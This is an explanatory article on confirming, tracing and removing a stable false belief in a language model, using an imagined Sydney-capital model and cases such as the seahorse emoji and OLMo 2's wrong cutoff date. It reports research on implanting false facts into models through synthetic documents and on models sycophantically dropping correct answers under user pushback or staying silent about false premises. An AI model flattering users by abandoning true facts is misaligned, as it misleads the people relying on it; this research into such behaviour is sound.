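# Finding and removing one specific false belief in a trained language model

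## What a false belief in a language model is and how it gets there

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Nobody enters facts by hand, so nobody can simply look up why the model gives a particular answer. Many of the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. A false belief is a stable error, in which the model consistently asserts or relies on a false proposition across different wordings and tasks. Calling this a belief does not imply that the model is conscious.

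The running example is an imaginary model that falsely believes the capital of Australia is Sydney, rather than Canberra. All figures for this model are illustrative. Real models have made similar statements. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which models answered "Toronto" instead of "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada. In a reasoning trace printed in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small DeepSeek model called Sydney "the capital" before giving a wrong answer about the Opera House, though it could have meant the capital of the state of New South Wales.

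### Tokens, weights and the stages of training

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a long chain of calculations (the layers). The weights are the adjustable numbers in these calculations. The result is a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

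The loss measures how badly the model predicted a passage. It adds up, over all the tokens,

loss = −Σ log P(token | the tokens before it; the weights)

Suppose the Sydney model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.35 after "The capital of Australia is". The loss is then −ln 0.35, about 1.05, on a page that continues with "Canberra", and about 0.60 on a page that continues with "Sydney". The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and training moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training on either page therefore slightly raises the probability of the city it names, whether or not that city is the capital.

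Language models are trained in stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in 4 trillion tokens of general text. Mid-training continued the same kind of prediction on another 50 billion tokens, while the size of the weight changes shrank to zero. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers to prompts. Ai2 then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generated its own answers and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. The stages after mid-training are called post-training.

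### When it is fair to speak of belief

Murray Shanahan, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), argued that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because its basic function is to generate likely continuations of word sequences and it does not inhabit the world that human speakers share. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that one cannot infer how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. They would call a model's internal state belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used when the model produces its output.

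Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict their behavior, leaving aside the nature of mind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease, and requested 16 different outputs per case, from stated probabilities to bets. From some of these outputs they inferred a degree of belief between 0 and 1, then used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weak models did much worse, which matters here because most controlled experiments on false facts use small models. The cases were also open questions rather than settled facts like capitals, so the result supports attributing beliefs to models in general more than it supports any claim about a model's belief about Sydney.

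For a single fact, a simpler measure exists. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, treat a belief as a preference between two competing answers:

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

A negative value means that the model favours the falsehood. For the Sydney model, it is ln 0.35 − ln 0.55, or about −0.45. The value covers only one wording at a time, so a negative value is evidence of a false belief but not proof. Some errors don't come from a belief. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so a developer would have no particular proposition to remove.

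### How a fact is acquired and lost

To study how a model learns facts during training, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed training partly trained versions of Olmo, Ai2's open model family. Every 100 steps they inserted short passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, some ten times in paraphrase, and some only once. The team then tracked the probability the model gave the key words, both in the original sentences and in reworded ones.

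That probability jumped right after each exposure and sank again while training went on with other text. The next exposure lifted it once more. The loss of the gain followed a regular curve:

change in the retained share ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are two points in the training that follows the last exposure. Forgetting is thus fast at first and then ever slower. For the original sentences, the constant a lay between 0.20 and 0.26 after exact repeats and between 0.18 and 0.21 after paraphrases. Exact repeats produced the bigger jumps, but they also faded faster, and by the end of the run the two methods stood about level.

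Chang and colleagues conclude that a "learnability threshold" must exist. If mentions of a fact are so far apart that the model loses the gain from one before it sees the next, the gains don't accumulate, however long training lasts. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025) says that popular facts recur often enough to pass this threshold. The threshold is still an extrapolation from the fitted curves, but if it exists, it should apply to falsehoods too.

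In newer work, Banaei and colleagues also found that a document's effect fades as training continues, but that post-training removes little of it. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with several thousand new documents swapped in, and compared the result with Ai2's own run, which used otherwise identical data. One exposure raised the probability of a new document by only about 2% per token on average. Documents from the first 4,000 of almost 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect. For papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. After the full post-training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained. The team measured the likelihood of whole documents, not answers to questions, but the result is still a reason not to rely on post-training alone to remove a false belief.

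*LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing facts through pretraining, found that how often a fact appears in the training data does not alone determine whether a model learns or forgets it. Later training can matter more. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained one fact into a model and then ten others. The first fact survived in 8 to 9% of cases when the later facts came as bare repeated statements, and in 44 to 48% when they came as varied examples. The format used to teach the first fact made little difference.

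### Routes by which a falsehood enters

The simplest way for a model to acquire a false belief is to train on text that states it. Churina and colleagues continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on passages about 52 well-established facts, and varied the share of passages that gave a wrong answer. When 10% of the passages were wrong, the models preferred the wrong answer in 5 to 9% of cases. This rose to 27 to 33% when half the passages were wrong, and to over 55% when 90% were. The models' preferences tended to switch abruptly, after long stretches without change. Because the extra training text covered only these facts, the shares of wrong passages describe what a model's recent training contained about a fact, not how much of the web is wrong.

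*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether true statements have an advantage in training because they agree with each other while errors vary. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. The largest model in the main experiment (86 million weights) gave it 59% when the errors were random, but 49%, which is no preference, when they all followed one consistent false rule. The pattern has exceptions: correct solutions had some advantage over one other single-rule error. Still, the correct answer in the running example may have little advantage, since people who get Australia's capital wrong presumably tend to get it wrong in the same way.

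A model can also learn a falsehood that hardly any document states, when the, true fact appears much less often than a similar one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a corpus that contains "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times for every "Brand B shoes are blue". A model can lower its loss by associating "red" with "shoes are" and ignoring the brand, which leads it to predict that Brand B shoes are red too. In the paper's notation, the model should learn P(o | s, p), the probability of the object given the subject and relation, but it uses P(o | p), which omits the subject. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that the rate of such errors rises with the logarithm of how many times more common the dominant fact is.

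In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models for film directors, song performers and the birthplaces of basketball players. Depending on the dataset, 40 to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were better known than the correct ones. This tendency was strongest for basketball, where accuracy was lowest. For films and songs, most models were also more confident in a wrong answer the more often it appeared on the same Wikipedia page as the subject of the question. The false belief that Sydney is Australia's capital fits this pattern well, because Sydney is better known than Canberra and probably appears on more pages with the word "Australia".

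True data can also produce false beliefs. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained five models on facts about invented people. For a fifth of these people, the data gave both a country of residence and a programming language, with each country arbitrarily paired with one language. For the rest, it gave only the country. The models extended the pairing to everyone else, inferring, for example, that "Raul" codes in Java from where he lives. With ten candidate answers, a random ordering would put the paired language at rank 4.5 on average (counting from 0). Four of the models put it between 0.15 and 1.5, and the fifth at 3.6. The same process also yields correct inferences, such as that someone who lives in Paris speaks French. A model could come to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital in this way, by generalizing from countries such as France and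 Japan, whose best-known city is the capital. It could also derive one false belief from another.

Post-training can also introduce a false belief, either directly, when a fine-tuning example contains the falsehood, or indirectly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models learn new facts slowly in fine-tuning and that, once learned, these facts raise the rate of false answers to other questions. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced all fine-tuning questions of one type, such as what a person studied, with questions about people new to the model. Accuracy on the same type of question about familiar people fell by more than half. The models had come to give less weight to the name in the question. Rewards can add to the problem, since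 a model that gets no credit for "I don't know" scores better by guessing confidently.

These routes leave different traces, which complicates the search for a source. An investigator has a document to find and delete only when the model learned the falsehood from text that states it. If Canberra was mentioned too rarely, the cause is partly something missing from the data. If the model extended a pattern, every document involved may be true. In some cases, a model even learns a claim from documents that deny it.

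### What "removal" can mean

A developer trying to remove the Sydney belief might want any of four results. The least demanding is that the model stops saying "Sydney", even if it now gives another wrong answer, such as "Melbourne". The model may also keep a trace of the belief after that. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, the wording of a trained fact could stay more probable than it was before training, even after the model had stopped answering questions about it.

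The model might instead say that it does not know. This is safer than a false answer, but Liu and colleagues object that it hides the error without fixing it, and that models trained this way can start declining to answer too often.

A model that gives the true answer, "Canberra", is more useful, but even that can be shallow. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capitals and then had them play a card game that depended on the answers. A correct factual answer did not guarantee a correct decision in the game. They also used misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, and models kept claiming there had been arson arrests even where their answers no longer gave the inflated number.

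The most demanding aim is for the model to reason from the truth everywhere. Testing this requires questions that depend on the fact without asking for it directly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) contains good examples about the false claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. One asks for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that suits the climate and altitude, and another asks for the capital's rough height above sea level. For the Sydney model, one could ask how long it takes to drive from the Opera House to the national parliament. An answer of ten minutes would show that the old belief still affects the model's answers, even if it names Canberra when asked for the capital.

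The choice among these aims decides what counts as success, so it should come before any repair. The job then runs in this order:

1. Confirm that the model holds the belief, and measure how deep it goes.
2. Search the training data for likely sources.
3. Test whether those sources caused the belief.
4. Choose a repair: edit the weights, unlearn the belief or train the model further.
5. Check what else the repair changed.

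## Confirming that the model holds the belief and measuring how deep it goes

The first sign of a false belief is usually a single wrong answer. Suppose a user sends in a screenshot in which the model calls Sydney the capital of Australia. The error may come from the weights, but it may also come from a web page the model had just retrieved, hidden instructions in the prompt, the user's insistence, the format of the task or chance. The developer should rule out these other causes before searching trillions of tokens of training data, because the search would be wasted if one of them produced the error.

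### Ruling out other causes

Chance is the easiest to check. A model usually draws its next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same question can get different answers. At its probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, the Sydney model will say "Sydney" about 11 times in 20 attempts and "Canberra" about 7 times. The standard error of a share p measured over n attempts is

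√(p(1 − p) / n)

or about 0.11 for 20 attempts and 0.05 for 100. One correct answer therefore proves little, and neither does one wrong answer. Only a wrong answer that keeps coming back, unlike the scattered dates for Kalai's birthday, is worth pursuing.

The answer could also come from text in the model's context. Chatbots often run with a system prompt that the user cannot see, and with search results pasted in. To check, a tester can ask again with search switched off, no system prompt and an empty conversation. If the model no longer answers "Sydney", the weights alone probably did not produce that answer.

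A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, can help with large numbers of logged answers. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained one to tell answers from memory apart from answers taken from the prompt. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used three kinds of prompt to check whether a model could produce a name from the page without seeing the passage. They deleted every mention of the name if the model could produce it, so that it had to recall the name, and otherwise left the name in for the model to take from the text. Each passage ended in a cue such as "The [description] is called ...". The dataset, AttriWiki, has 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

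As the model began its answer, the team recorded the hidden state of every layer, which is the list of numbers that the layer passes on. The probe averages these lists, giving some layers more weight than others, and turns the result into a probability:

h̄ = Σ αₗ hₗ

P(the answer comes from memory) = σ(w · h̄ + b)

Here hₗ is the hidden state of layer l, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training finds the values of α, w and b. On passages from new articles, the probe had a macro-F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Reading the hidden state at the end of the name instead raised the score to between 0.94 and 0.96. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed part of the answer, but not most of it.

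The probe attributed 87% of answers to the passage when memory and the passage could each supply the answer, and 92% to memory when the passage was irrelevant. A model given a relevant page thus seems to rely mostly on that page, so an answer collected with search on is weak evidence of what the weights hold. The probe's accuracy fell to 0.72 on passages that contained the right answer in an unrelated context. It also identifies only the source of an answer, so it can't show whether an answer from memory is correct. For a single suspected belief, asking again without the context takes less work than using the probe and is more convincing.

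The user may also have talked the model into the error. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of whether models keep their correct answers about climate science when challenged. The models answered about 90% of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson (2026), in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model changed some of its answers, and that roughly eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement. Under sustained pressure, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*.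 So if the user in the screenshot had already written "Surely it's Sydney?", the answer is almost no evidence that the model holds the false belief. The developer has to ask the question without hinting at either city.

Some tasks lead a model to pass on a falsehood that it would correct if someone simply stated it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false premises and gave each to eight models both alone and within a routine task that included some background, a required output format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they were presented alone but only 10% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99% to 68%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which had the smallest drop, fell from 99% to 80%.

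To find out whether the models had overlooked the errors, Chen and colleagues compared 134 pairs of prompts in a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The false words were about equally surprising to the model in both forms (the correlation was 0.96), and its hidden states at those words were nearly identical. They conclude that the model registers the error and fails only when it selects a response. That is plausible, though some of the silence is due to the instruction not to comment. Either way, polishing a speech about "our capital, Sydney" without objecting doesn't show that a model believes the claim.

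### Building the test panel

If the model still answers "Sydney" after these checks, the developer needs a fixed set of questions to ask it before and after the repair. A direct question alone is not enough. Brink and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' recall of facts varied substantially with the language, paraphrase and form of the prompt. The panel below has seven kinds of item. Each row covers five wordings with 20 answers each, and the scores are illustrative.

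| Kind of item | Example | Fits Sydney | Fits Canberra | Neither or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What is the capital of Australia? | 56 | 35 | 9 |
| Paraphrase | Which city is Australia's seat of government? | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Other language | Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ? | 47 | 40 | 13 |
| Reversed question | Of which country, if any, is Sydney the capital? | 68 | 20 | 12 |
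| Several steps | Is Australia's capital on the coast? | 58 | 29 | 13 |
| Practical task | I have a meeting at Australia's parliament. Where should I book a hotel? | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Challenge after "Sydney" | Are you sure? I thought it was Canberra. | 24 | 69 | 7 |

"Sydney" leads in the first five rows, which is enough to confirm the belief. The reversed question is weaker evidence than its score suggests, because it mentions Sydney, which makes "Australia" a likely answer anyway. In the practical task the two cities score equally, perhaps because texts about the parliament often mention Canberra. The belief is uneven across tests, and a developer who had tested only hotel bookings might have missed it.

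The last column matters because a panel that recorded only whether the model says "Sydney" would count a change from a correct answer to an uncertain one as a success. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts such changes separately from changes to a wrong answer. In its tests, instructions against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, reduced several kinds of shift towards the user's false belief but sometimes made correct answers uncertain.

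Some answers are also hard to score. According to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which covers five languages including English and Yoruba, models often obscure a correction with affirmative phrases and indirect wording. For example, "Great point, Sydney is a major centre, although Canberra hosts the parliament" mentions both cities without stating which is the capital. The developer should write the scoring rules before seeing any answers, and have people check a sample of the scores if another model does the scoring.

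The panel also needs controls, which are questions whose answers must not change. Some should cover facts close to the target belief that a careless repair could damage, such as Sydney being Australia's largest city and the site of the Opera House. Others should cover capitals that are also less famous than another city in their country, such as Ottawa and Ankara. A third group should be unrelated to geography. Each language needs its own controls. In the UNESCO test, average accuracy was 88.6% in English but 78.3% in Swahili, so a wrong answer in Swahili may reflect weaker knowledge in general rather than the false belief.

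Challenging the false belief needs a control too, such as a challenge to a true belief. Suppose the Sydney model correctly names Ottawa as Canada's capital, the user replies "I thought it was Toronto", and the model gives up Ottawa in 39 of 100 attempts. It gave up Sydney in 76 of 100. At least part of that 76 reflects a general tendency to agree with the user, and only the excess over 39 suggests that the model holds the false belief less firmly than a true one.

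For a fair comparison, the model settings must be the same before and after the repair, and part of the panel should stay hidden from the people who design the repair. If they saw all of it, they could train the model on the exact questions and raise its score without changing much else.

### Three tests of belief depth

The panel shows that the belief is present. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how deep such a belief goes, meaning how closely an altered fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They gave 24 false facts to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, ranging from subtle technical errors to claims as implausible as gravity following an inverse cube law. Their methods included further training on synthetic documents and stating the fact in the prompt. They then tested three properties: generality, robustness and internal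 representation.

Generality is how often the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The team asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. The score was the share of answers whose reasoning and estimate fitted the false fact better than the true one. For the Sydney model, a similar question would be how much it costs to rent offices for 500 civil servants in Australia's capital.

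A low score here can mislead, because a weak model may hold the belief but fail to connect it with office rents. A high score can also mislead, because models that were only given the false fact in their prompt, with no change to their weights, used it in their estimates too. Generality therefore cannot distinguish a belief from an instruction the model is following.

Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues asked models to criticize a text that contained the false fact, had them debate another model that argued against it, and let them reason longer before answering. The prompted models often dropped the claim, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it. In one example, a Qwen model still recommended 450°F after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

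Giving way under this test does not prove that a belief is shallow, because the model may give in easily on any subject. The UNESCO results show that models abandon even well-established facts under pressure. A model trained to stand its ground may also defend a claim that it never uses anywhere else, which makes a shallow belief look deep. Running the same challenges on true facts, as in the Ottawa example, helps detect both problems.

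### How a truth probe works

The third property is how the model represents the fact internally, and the tool for measuring it is another linear probe. The method assumes that the hidden states of true and false statements differ along some direction. To find it, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". They run each one through the model, record a hidden state h and fit the values w and b so that

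P(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

comes out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. They then apply the probe to statements it has not seen.

Suppose w · h + b is 1.4 for "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and −0.8 for the same sentence with "Canberra". The probabilities are then 0.80 and 0.31. The Sydney model represents the falsehood much as it represents true statements, which supports the diagnosis of a false belief. If the scores were reversed, its hidden states would separate truth from falsehood even though its answers did not. The developer should then reconsider the other causes, such as the task format or a tendency to agree with the user.

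In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, standard probes of this kind tended to classify false facts as true even when the facts came only from the prompt. The team therefore built a harder test, the adversarial probe. They trained 20 false and 20 true facts into one model, fitted a probe to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on implanted facts left out of the fitting. The probe identified most of the false facts but missed several of the most plausible ones, which concerned events just before or after the end of the model's training data.

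An adversarial probe can thus find a difference that the standard one misses, but it is harder to build for a belief that arose by accident, because nobody has a ready-made set of implanted facts that resembles the Sydney belief. The nearest substitute would be other falsehoods that the same model holds, and each would first have to pass its own panel.

A probe may also be detecting something other than truth. It picks up whatever best separates the statements used to fit it, which could be how familiar a sentence is. Since "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together, a probe for familiarity would rate the false statement highly even if the model did not believe it. Brink and colleagues had a similar problem. When they replaced their linear probe with a small neural network, the network did slightly better on ordinary passages but fell to 0.54, close to guessing, on the passages with misplaced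 answers. Even a probe that does track truth shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it answers.

Brink and colleagues note that each model needs its own probe, and that retraining the model often means retraining the probe. Every repair to a belief changes the weights, so a drop in the probe's score after a repair may mean that the belief is gone, or only that the old probe no longer fits. The developer should fit a new probe to the repaired model with the same statements, and check it on the controls before interpreting the result for Sydney.

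### The seahorse emoji

The seahorse emoji is a well-known real example of why these distinctions matter. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters and emoji, doesn't include one, yet in 2025 many leading models confidently answered that it did. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes a post by Theia Vogel, *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, and names GPT-5 and Claude among the models convinced that the emoji exists. Many people believe it too. Newer models may do better, so anyone using this example should first test it on the model they are studying.

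A panel should keep the question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" separate from the request "Show me the seahorse emoji." The question tests the belief, while the request also tests whether the model can print the emoji, which it can't because none exists. Some models responded to the request by printing one wrong emoji after another and correcting themselves each time.

Vogel studied this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to show which tokens those states would produce. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* relays an explanation of the mechanism. To print an emoji, a model has to build a hidden state close to the vector, or list of numbers, that represents that emoji in the output step. For the seahorse, it combines "seahorse" and "emoji", just as it would for an emoji that exists. The output step compares this combination with the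 vectors of all available tokens. No token completes a seahorse emoji, so the model outputs a nearby one, such as a fish or a horse. It has evidence of the error only once it processes that output as part of the text so far.

This inspection explains the strange behaviour well. It also supports the view that the model was not just being agreeable, since its internal state pointed to a seahorse emoji before any wrong one appeared. But it doesn't explain where the belief came from. Vogel suggests that models may have learned it from the many people who believe it, or inferred it because Unicode contains so many other sea creatures. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018, so some documents discuss one without claiming that it exists.

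Both explanations could be true, in which case the belief would have no single source. A developer could delete every forum post that mentions a seahorse emoji, retrain the model and get the same answer, because the model could still infer that the emoji exists from the whale, octopus and crab emojis. The same would be true of the Sydney belief if the model had inferred it from other capitals.

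## Searching the training data for documents that state the falsehood

A false belief may have no single source, as with the seahorse emoji, but a developer has to search the training data to find out. Lexical search takes the least compute. It finds training documents that share words or phrases with a query, without using the model's weights. Once the training data are indexed, a search takes seconds and returns documents that a person can read and judge.

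### Ranking documents by their words

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents against a query. It gives a document points for each query word it contains, and more points for rare words than for common ones. Repeating a word raises the score, but each repetition adds less than the one before. Long documents need more mentions to reach the same score, because they contain more of every word. The version on the Stanford NLP Group's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook page, is

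score = Σ log(N / df) · (k₁ + 1) · tf / (k₁ · (1 − b + b · L / Lₐ) + tf)

The sum runs over the words of the query. N is the number of documents in the collection, df is the number that contain the word, and tf is how often the word occurs in the document being scored. L is that document's length and Lₐ is the average length. k₁ controls how soon repeated occurrences of a word stop adding much to the score, and b controls how much document length affects it. Reasonable values are 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.75 for b.

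Suppose a developer searches for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in a collection where "capital" appears in one document in 50, "Australia" in one in 100 and "Sydney" in one in 400. The other words appear in almost every document, so they add almost nothing to a document's score. With k₁ at 1.2, three documents would score as follows.

| Document | Length (average = 1) | "capital" | "Australia" | "Sydney" | Score |
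|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.6 |
| Post saying that Sydney is not the capital of Australia | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21.6 |
| Travel guide that calls Sydney the capital of New South Wales | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 23.9 |

BM25 ranks the travel guide first, although everything in it is true, and gives the post that denies the falsehood the same score as the post that asserts it. BM25 ignores word order, and "not" isn't in the query. A person or a model therefore has to sort the top results into documents that assert the claim, deny it or only mention its subject. Even so, in some experiments BM25 has been better than gradient-based methods at finding the source of a fact.

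### Finding exact phrases in trillions of tokens

Searching for whole phrases solves the problem of word order. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from one of Ai2's Olmo models and finds the parts that occur word for word in the training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the data include 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through post-training.

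Scanning the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the team built a suffix array. A suffix is the text from a given position to the end of the corpus. The array lists every position, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that starts there, so all occurrences of "capital of Australia" are next to each other. To find them, a program compares the phrase with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. This takes about 40 steps for trillions of tokens.

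For each token of the answer, the tool finds the longest match in the corpus that starts there. This takes one lookup per token, rather than a series of lookups for longer and longer phrases. The tool looks up all the text from that token to the end of the answer. That text is almost never in the corpus, but the lookup shows where it would fall in the alphabetical list, and one of the two entries next to that position must start with the longest match. The tool runs the lookups for all tokens in parallel, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Matches can't run past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

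Most of these matches are stock phrases. To filter them out, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, rounded up. When the team switched from keeping the longest matches to keeping the rarest, the share of cases in which the first document was relevant rose from 57% to 64%.

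For each remaining match, the tool fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

With the final settings, GPT-4o rated the first document relevant in 63% of those conversations and the top five in 55%. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it did not state what the answer states. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes a case where the tool failed to trace a false statement. He asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the model wrongly said that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents he saw in the tool had anything to do with him. One, about another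 man, matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". This is a single trial, but it shows that the tool can return documents that match only the wording around a false statement when the model put the statement together itself.

The tool's settings suit a reader exploring an answer better than a developer investigating a false belief. From an answer as short as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the tool would keep only one match and show at most ten documents. A developer would do better to query the underlying index, infini-gram, which counts every occurrence of a phrase and can retrieve the documents. Comparing the counts for "capital of Australia is Sydney" and "capital of Australia is Canberra" would be a sensible start. However, the first count would include pages that repeat the phrase while correcting the error, such as one that says "Many people think the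 capital of Australia is Sydney, but it is Canberra".

Exact search also misses every other wording. "Australia's capital, Sydney" needs its own query, as does the French "Sydney est la capitale de l'Australie". The developer can list such variants, starting with the paraphrases and translations on the test panel. But no list will catch every document that only implies the falsehood, such as a short story whose hero flies to Sydney to address the national parliament. If the search finds nothing, the model may have inferred the belief, or the developer may have missed the right wording.

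A matching document doesn't prove that the model learned the falsehood from it, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading matches that way. "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause," Ai2's Hanna Hajishirzi told GeekWire, adding that the connection made intuitive sense. GeekWire also reported that Anthropic had studied how its model Claude works out 36 + 59 and traced the answer to calculations inside the model. Ai2 then found the same sum, with its answer of 95, several times in its own training data. A model could therefore have either memorized the answer or calculated it, and only training again without those documents could distinguish between the two.

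### A false date in OLMo 2

Ai2 has used OLMoTrace to trace a false belief in its own model. OLMo 2 13B said that its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, was August 2023, but Ai2 gives December 2023. According to *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, HKUST Library's summary of Ai2's launch post from April 2025, Ai2 traced the wrong date to the post-training data and used the finding to refine the 32B model. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* also attributes the error to fine-tuning examples.

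Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), the release post for the larger model, says that Ai2 removed fine-tuning examples that mentioned a date cutoff. Ai2 also removed preferred answers that mentioned one from the pairs of better and worse answers. The mentions came from the process that generated synthetic data. Another model had probably written these examples and given its own cutoff, though the post doesn't say so.

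Ai2 published the filtered datasets, so anyone can check that the mentions are gone. It is less clear that the belief is gone, because the post includes no test of what the 32B model says about its cutoff. Even a correct answer would have been weak evidence that the filtering worked, because the 32B model is more than twice the size of the 13B and trained on more tokens, and Ai2 also changed some of its mathematical data. A clean test would repeat the post-training of the 13B model with only the cutoff examples removed.

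The filter also removed a false date without adding the true one. The model might then answer that the date is unknown, or give a guess based on the most recent events in its data. The true date isn't entirely clear either. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) reports on research by Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and others, which found that a model's claimed cutoff often doesn't match its actual knowledge. One way to estimate the effective date is to measure how well the model predicts versions of the same document from different times.

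This search was relatively easy. Post-training data make up about 0.05% of the documents used to train OLMo 2 32B, and statements about a model's own cutoff are formulaic and unlikely to appear on ordinary web pages. The Sydney belief is harder to trace because its likely sources are spread over billions of pages and use some of the most common words in the language.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

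A nonsense phrase is easier to trace, even for people who can't see the training data. Retraction Watch (2025) reported in February that nearly two dozen scientific articles mentioned "vegetative electron microscopy" or a "vegetative electron microscope". Neither exists; the real technique is scanning electron microscopy. According to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for scientific fraud. Magazinov found a probable origin in two papers from the 1950s. Both were printed in columns, and whoever digitized them had let the text run straight across, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

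*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) describes a second origin. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, probably because of a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

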